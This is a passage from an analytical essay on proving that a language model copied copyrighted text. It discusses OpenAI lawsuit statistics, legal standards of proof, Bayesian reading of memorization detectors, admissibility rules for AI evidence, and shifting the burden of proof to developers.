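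| Experts for the *Times*, the *Daily News* group and Ziff Davis, over 250 million prompts | Parts of fewer than 2.6% of these publishers' articles; on average under 4.4% of each of those |

The longest verbatim passages that the publishers' experts found in user conversations had 29 and 43 words, both shorter than the lullaby's verse. For the novelists' books, OpenAI's expert found 14 instances in the same 20 million conversations, the longest with 122 words. The novelists' expert used more than 5.3 million prompts, mostly passages from the books, and extracted up to 1,899 consecutive words of *A Game of Thrones*.

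The low and high figures can both be correct because they measure different things. For any one work,

P(regurgitation in a conversation) = P(the user makes a request that could bring the text out) × P(the text comes out, given such a request)

Suppose one conversation in 100,000 includes a request that could bring out a publisher's article, and one such request in ten does so. The overall rate is then one in a million, close to OpenAI's figure, even though the model often recites articles in response to such requests. Counting conversations estimates the overall rate. Targeted testing mainly measures how often those requests succeed, and the experts chose prompts and settings to make that happen as often as possible. The logs are therefore better evidence of how much harm users caused, while the tests better show what the model had memorized.

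The 2.6% could still represent many articles. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works. If the 2.6% applied to nearly all of them, the experts would have extracted parts of up to 280,000 articles. Finding nothing in 68,000 outputs also doesn't rule out occasional copying. If one output in 23,000 contained a copied passage, a test of that size would still find none about one time in twenty.

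The News Plaintiffs dispute the sample and want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on it. They say OpenAI deleted or compressed billions of conversations and replaced about a tenth of the 20 million they had selected. If the missing tenth had contained copied passages at ten times the usual rate, the overall rate would roughly double, to a little over two in a million. The replacements may matter more for live web retrieval, because the plaintiffs say the missing conversations used it unusually often.

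In an earlier order, from March 2026, a magistrate judge told OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 88 million conversations from before it installed its regurgitation filter, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports. These could help separate what the model tended to do from what the filter stopped. The novelists later found 31 instances of recitation in 108 million conversations, which equals the 20 million and the 88 million combined. If they searched both sets, recitation of their books was rare even without the filter.

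On October 23, the publishers filed a 76-page brief opposing OpenAI's and Microsoft's motions, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). The US government has supported the fair use defense. In early November, the parties were still waiting for Judge Stein's ruling, and a trial remains possible.

### A rare event among a billion users

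A rate of 0.00012% sounds negligible, but OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* puts the number of people who use its models each week at over a billion. If each of them has one conversation a week and the rate from the logs still holds, the expected number of regurgitations is

1,000,000,000 × 0.0000012 = 1,200 a week

If instances of regurgitation are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−expected number). Even at the lowest rate in the publishers' analyses, we would expect about 20 a week, so the chance of a week with none would be about two in a billion. Newer models may recite less, but the rate would have to fall very far before a developer could expect none. These figures cover only the articles in one lawsuit, not songs.

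The result is very different for a single work. If the 1,200 weekly events were spread evenly over 10.8 million articles, each article would be copied about once in 170 years. They are certainly not spread evenly, since a few widely copied texts probably account for most of them. But a developer that doesn't know which texts those are can be almost sure that its model will copy something this week and still have no particular reason to expect it to copy this lullaby.

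Courts have faced this problem before in tort law. The builder of a skyscraper may know from experience that some worker will be hurt, yet courts do not treat the injury as intentional. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, would therefore count a defendant's substantial certainty of harm as intent only when the expected victim is a particular person or someone in a small class of potential victims.

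By that standard, a developer's near certainty that its model will reproduce some songs does not amount to an intent to copy this one. It could still support a finding of negligence, which was enough for the Munich court to award damages against OpenAI. The songwriter would have a stronger argument for intent if the developer's own tests had put the song on a short list of texts the model was almost certain to recite, and the developer had released the model anyway.

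## How does this evidence compare with legal standards of proof?

A songwriter who sues over the lullaby in the US only has to show that copying is more likely than not, which is the standard of proof in most US civil cases. American lawyers call this a preponderance of the evidence, and British lawyers call it the balance of probabilities. The songwriter wins on that point if the court puts the chance of copying at 51%, but loses if the court puts it at exactly 50%.

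American courts require clear and convincing evidence in some civil cases with more serious consequences, such as committing someone to a psychiatric hospital against their will. English civil courts have no such middle standard. Prosecutors in both countries must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, so a US prosecutor charging someone with criminal infringement would have to prove both the copying and the willfulness to that standard.

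Courts rarely attach numbers to the two higher standards of proof. In 1978, Judge Jack Weinstein asked his colleagues on the federal court in Brooklyn to try. Those who gave figures put clear and convincing evidence at 60% to 75% and proof beyond a reasonable doubt at 76% to 95%.

### Inferring what somebody knew

The same standards apply to states of mind. The English judge Lord Justice Bowen said in 1885 that the state of a man's mind is as much a fact as the state of his digestion, though very hard to prove. Courts can't observe it, so they infer it from what people did, said and stood to gain. Hand believed Kern partly because Kern had little reason to steal a bass line. If Kern had backdated his manuscript, Hand would probably have drawn the opposite conclusion.

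These inferences depend on experience with other people. A judge knows that someone who backdates a manuscript usually has something to hide. Judges have no comparable experience with language models, and what they know about people can mislead them. A songwriter who volunteers that a verse is brand new is probably sincere or lying, but the same sentence from a chatbot may just be a stock phrase.

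Courts are also limited in how far they can turn such inferences into rules. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a judge in a murder trial should not have told jurors that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of their acts. Jurors could have thought the instruction relieved the prosecution of its burden of proving intent. Jurors may still infer intent from the evidence.

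### What an alarm is worth

Suppose an expert has a detector that catches 80% of the passages a model has memorized and wrongly flags 1% of the others. These rates are hypothetical. The chance that a flagged passage was not memorized also depends on how common memorized passages are, so it is not necessarily 1%.

Suppose the expert runs the detector on a million passages, and the model has memorized 1 in 1,000 of them:

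| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Not memorized | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,790 | 989,210 | 1,000,000 |

Only 800 of the 10,790 flagged passages, or about 7%, are memorized. Most of the flags are false because passages that aren't memorized far outnumber those that are.

More generally, if p is the probability that the model has memorized the passage, judged on all the other evidence, then

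P(memorized | flagged) = 0.8p / (0.8p + 0.01(1 − p))

If other evidence already makes memorization as likely as not, p is 0.5 and the result is 0.4 / 0.405, or about 99%. The same alarm can therefore leave a court with a 7% or a 99% probability of memorization, depending on how likely memorization was before the alarm.

The calculation is simpler with odds. An alarm is 80 times as likely for a memorized passage as for another passage (0.8 / 0.01), so it multiplies the odds by 80. To end up above even odds, the court must start above odds of 1 to 80, which is a probability of 1/81, or about 1.2%. The higher standards need a higher starting point:

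| Standard | Probability the court wants | Probability needed before the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| More likely than not | Above 50% | Above 1.2% |
| Clear and convincing, if we put it at 75% | 75% | 3.6% |
| Beyond reasonable doubt, if we put it at 95% | 95% | 19.2% |

A starting point of 1 in 1,000 might suit a passage picked at random from a chatbot's output, but the lullaby's verse is in court because it matches a song. Sixty nearly identical words already make copying close to certain, so the detector would add very little. The detector would matter more if only eight or ten words matched, since those might be a stock phrase.

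A negative result from the detector doesn't clear the developer either. The detector misses a fifth of memorized passages, so if the court started with a 50% chance that the model had memorized the passage, a negative result would still leave a 17% chance.

Testing many passages and reporting only the alarms could make an alarm look like stronger evidence than it is. If a publisher tests 1,000 passages that the model has not memorized, it should expect about ten false alarms, any of which could look damning on its own.

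The other mistake is to count the same fact twice. Multiplying the odds by 80 is correct only if the 1% error rate applies to passages like the one in dispute. Suppose the detector also responds to predictable rhymes and wrongly flags 20% of stock nursery phrases. An alarm on such a phrase would multiply the odds by only 4, raising a 50% chance to 80% rather than 99%. The phrase's familiarity would explain both the match with the song and the alarm.

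Real error rates are hard to establish. Fu, Uzuner and colleagues reviewed 50 papers on detecting whether a text was in a model's training data in *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (2024). They sorted the methods' assumptions into eight types and tested three. Methods relying on those three could do no better than random guessing on text used in training. One method in the review replaces words with synonyms and treats a drop in probability as a sign that the model has seen the original, but a rare synonym would lower the probability anyway.

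Detecting training data is harder than detecting memorized text, because a model can train on a page without memorizing it. The detector in the example may therefore still be possible, but these results show why a court should ask how its error rates were measured. A detector that only guesses flags both kinds of passage equally often, so a flag from it doesn't change the odds.

### From "memorized" to "knew"

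An alarm is evidence of copying in fact because it makes it more likely that the words came from training data. It doesn't show that they came from the plaintiff's song or that copyright protects them. Haviv and colleagues stress that researchers infer memorization from attempts to extract text and do not observe it directly. They cite Nicholas Carlini, a leading researcher on extraction, who cautioned that these attempts give lower bounds on what a model has memorized and don't reflect its average behavior.

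To find that the model knew it was reciting, a court needs a further step. A model can't know it is reciting a memorized passage unless it has memorized one, so

P(knew) = P(memorized) × P(knew | memorized)

The detector provides evidence only for the first factor, whether the model memorized the verse. Even if the court is 98.8% sure that it did, and thinks there is a 50% chance that a reciting model knows it is reciting, the probability that the model knowingly recited the verse is 49.4%, just short of more likely than not.

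A more accurate detector would not supply the second factor. To measure how often a detector catches memorized passages, researchers need passages they already know the model has memorized. To measure how often it catches knowing recitation, they would likewise need a set of recitations they already know the model was aware of. Nobody has such a set, because people disagree about what would belong in it.

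Someone must first decide what it means for a model to know that it is copying. If it means having a familiarity signal that affects the output, the probe experiments are relevant, though they have shown little such effect to date. If knowing requires conscious experience, none of the experiments described so far would help.

### When two tests give different verdicts

Even the first factor can depend on how an expert measures memorization. In *Probe Choice Changes Canary-Memorization Verdicts*, Fan, Zhuang and Li (2026) planted labels containing random sixteen-character codes in a seven-billion-parameter model. They then trained the model further on material without the codes and used three tests to see whether its memorization of the codes had changed. One test averages the loss over the first 20 tokens of a label, another averages it over the code alone, and the third checks whether the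 model outputs the exact label.

Three cases produced conflicting results (a higher loss means worse prediction):

| Further training | Loss, first 20 tokens | Loss, code only | Exact recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding items on a screen | +0.0001 | +0.0133 | Fell from 100% to 88% |
| Refusing harmful requests | +0.0150 | +0.0004 | Stayed at 100% |
| Finding items on a screen, in a model that had barely learned the codes | −0.0070 | +0.0076 | Stayed at 0% |

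In the first case, the 20-token test missed the damage because nearly all of it was in the last token of the code, which the test didn't cover. The model hadn't really lost the codes, since it produced 58 of 60 when given sixteen tries at each. In the second case, the same test suggested that the memory had weakened, but about 99% of the change came from ordinary words before the code. In the third, the test suggested that the model's memory of the codes had improved, although it still couldn't produce any of them. Fan and colleagues leave that case unresolved.

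Fan and colleagues chose these cases after seeing the results, and all of them come from one model, so the study doesn't show how often the tests give conflicting results. But the cases illustrate how a dispute could arise in court. Suppose the developer says that later training removed the song from its model. One expert could average over the opening of the verse and find no change, while another found that the model no longer produced the verse's oddest line. Fan and colleagues recommend reporting several tests together, allowing at least four attempts at exact recall, and including decoys (similar codes that the model has never seen). A judge could also have the two sides agree on the tests before anyone runs them.

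### Getting the result into evidence

Before a US jury hears any of this, a judge has to admit it. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party calling a qualified expert must show that, more likely than not,

- the expert's knowledge will help the jury;
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
- it comes from reliable principles and methods;
- the expert has applied them reliably to the case.

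In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested that judges consider, among other things, whether anyone has tested a method and how often it errs. A 2023 amendment added the words "more likely than not" to Rule 702 because many courts had been leaving the rule's requirements for the jury to weigh.

The judge applies this standard to the detection method, not to the claim of copying. A detector with well-established error rates could meet the standard even though its alarm raises the chance of memorization only from 0.1% to 7%. A careful expert would therefore report that the alarm multiplies the odds of memorization by 80 and leave the jury to combine that with the other evidence. DNA analysts often present their results similarly.

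Rule 702 covers experts who rely on AI, but it is less clear what happens if no expert testifies. Suppose an employee of the songwriter's publisher, with no technical training, runs the verse through an AI program and tells the jury that the output was a 97% chance of copying. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, proposed a new Rule 707 for such cases. The rule would require the output to meet Rule 702's reliability standards, as if a human expert had given the opinion.

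After mixed public comments, the committee revised the draft in May 2026 but did not send it forward. Under the revised draft, an expert would ordinarily have to explain how the system reliably produced its result, though in exceptional cases other proof could be enough, such as convincing validation studies with a low error rate. According to its explanatory note, judges should ask whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, whether independent evaluators have had access to it, and whether someone could reproduce or audit the output. Similar circumstances matter because a detector tested only on software licenses might well fail on a lullaby. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the result unless an expert can show how the system was trained and that it rarely errs.

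Rule 707 may never take effect. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reports that any version is more than three years away. According to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, the committee scheduled an October symposium on whether it needs the rule. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are moving toward shelving the project.

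Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, would instead use the hearsay rule, which generally stops witnesses from repeating what other people told them as proof that it is true. He proposes extending the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026). The committee doubts that the present rule applies to these statements, because the rule's remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

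Under Bellin's approach, the parent could still testify that the chatbot claimed to have written the verse, if the testimony was meant to explain why the parent believed it was new. The songwriter's lawyer would have more trouble introducing a transcript in which the chatbot says it copied. But the hearsay rules let a plaintiff use an employee's statements about their work against the employer. A court that treated the chatbot as the developer's agent might admit the transcript, although a chatbot's answers about its sources are weak evidence.

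### Hidden minds and searchable models

Courts let plaintiffs prove copying through access and similarity because they can't search a songwriter's memory. Experts can examine a language model in ways that have no human equivalent:

| What the court wants to know | For a songwriter | For a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Did it encounter the song? | Witnesses, sales figures and radio schedules | A search of the training data |
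| Would it have written these words anyway? | Nobody can replay a life without the song | Experts can repeat the run, or at great cost train a model without the song |
| Did an internal state affect the result? | Nobody can remove one memory and ask for the song again | Researchers can alter activations and repeat the run |
| Who controls the evidence? | Nobody fully, including the songwriter | Mostly the developer |

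The last row weakens the others. Fu and colleagues checked ten leading models in October 2024 and found that none had disclosed its training data. An expert would also need the same weights, hidden instructions and sampling settings to repeat the parent's conversation. Developers replace their models often, so these may be gone by the time of a trial unless somebody has saved them.

This is a good argument for requiring developers to disclose more. Courts infer that a songwriter copied because direct evidence doesn't exist, but with a model, that evidence may be in the developer's files. Mukherjee and Chang argue that the burden of proof should fall on the party that can obtain the evidence most cheaply. They think disclosure alone would leave authors with too much work. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a sufficiently detailed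 summary of their training content. A songwriter is unlikely to learn from a summary of billions of pages whether one song is among them.

Buccafusco gives another reason to distrust the old presumptions. He argues that when nearly everyone has access to nearly every work, courts in effect assume copying, and that software that searches for similarities will make this worse. The detector example supports him, since a wider search turns up more coincidental similarities.

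But presumptions have advantages. A long match is excellent evidence of copying, and anyone can check it without an expert. If songwriters first had to search the training data, many would spend more on experts than a verse is worth. A search limited to exact copies could also wrongly clear the model. Disclosure could also expose users' private conversations in chat logs and any trade secrets in training records.

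Moving the burden of proof could also punish developers who copied nothing. Mukherjee and Chang acknowledge a 2017 warning by Mark Lemley that a strict rule against everything derived from an infringement could penalize valuable products that don't themselves infringe. A developer could rebut their presumption by showing that its data came from independent sources, rebuilding its model, or proving that the model had unlearned the material. But Fan and colleagues' results suggest that proof of unlearning may depend on who chooses the test.

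Current law is fairly lenient toward developers who lack records. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court can presume that lost electronic records were unfavorable to the party that lost them only if that party meant to deprive its opponent of them. If the loss was careless, the court can only order measures to cure the harm to the other side. The duty to preserve records begins when a party should expect a lawsuit, so the rule has little effect on a developer that never kept a list of its training pages.

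Combining the two approaches seems better than using either alone. A long, distinctive match would still support an inference of copying without any disclosure. If the match were shorter but more than a stock phrase, the developer would have to search its training data for the passage and near-copies of it, and let an expert test the model under a confidentiality order. If the developer had kept no usable records, it would have to prove that the words came from somewhere else.

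Suppose a court sees a ten-word match and estimates a 40% chance of copying. Under the ordinary rule, the songwriter loses, even if the developer's missing records would have settled the question. Shifting the burden of proof to the developer would not by itself change the result, because there would still be a 60% chance that the words came from somewhere else. The shift would help the songwriter only if the evidence were evenly balanced or the court required clear and convincing proof from the developer. If that standard were set at 75%, the developer would lose. But in six out of ten such cases the developer would have copied nothing, so the higher standard seems fair only for a developer that ignored a clear duty to keep records. That developer could have avoided the risk by keeping them, while the songwriter had no way to create them. A small company that builds on somebody else's model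 is less able to keep records, so it should be able to meet its duty by handing over what it received and naming its supplier.

The same reasoning doesn't apply to knowledge. A missing list of training pages is no evidence that the model detected it was reciting, and it shows little about what employees knew, unless they destroyed the list to hide something. If courts presumed willfulness whenever records were missing, the maximum award for one song would rise from $30,000 to $150,000 in those cases. A songwriter who wants the higher amount should still have to prove what somebody at the company knew. In a criminal case, the Constitution would not let a court make the defendant disprove intent.
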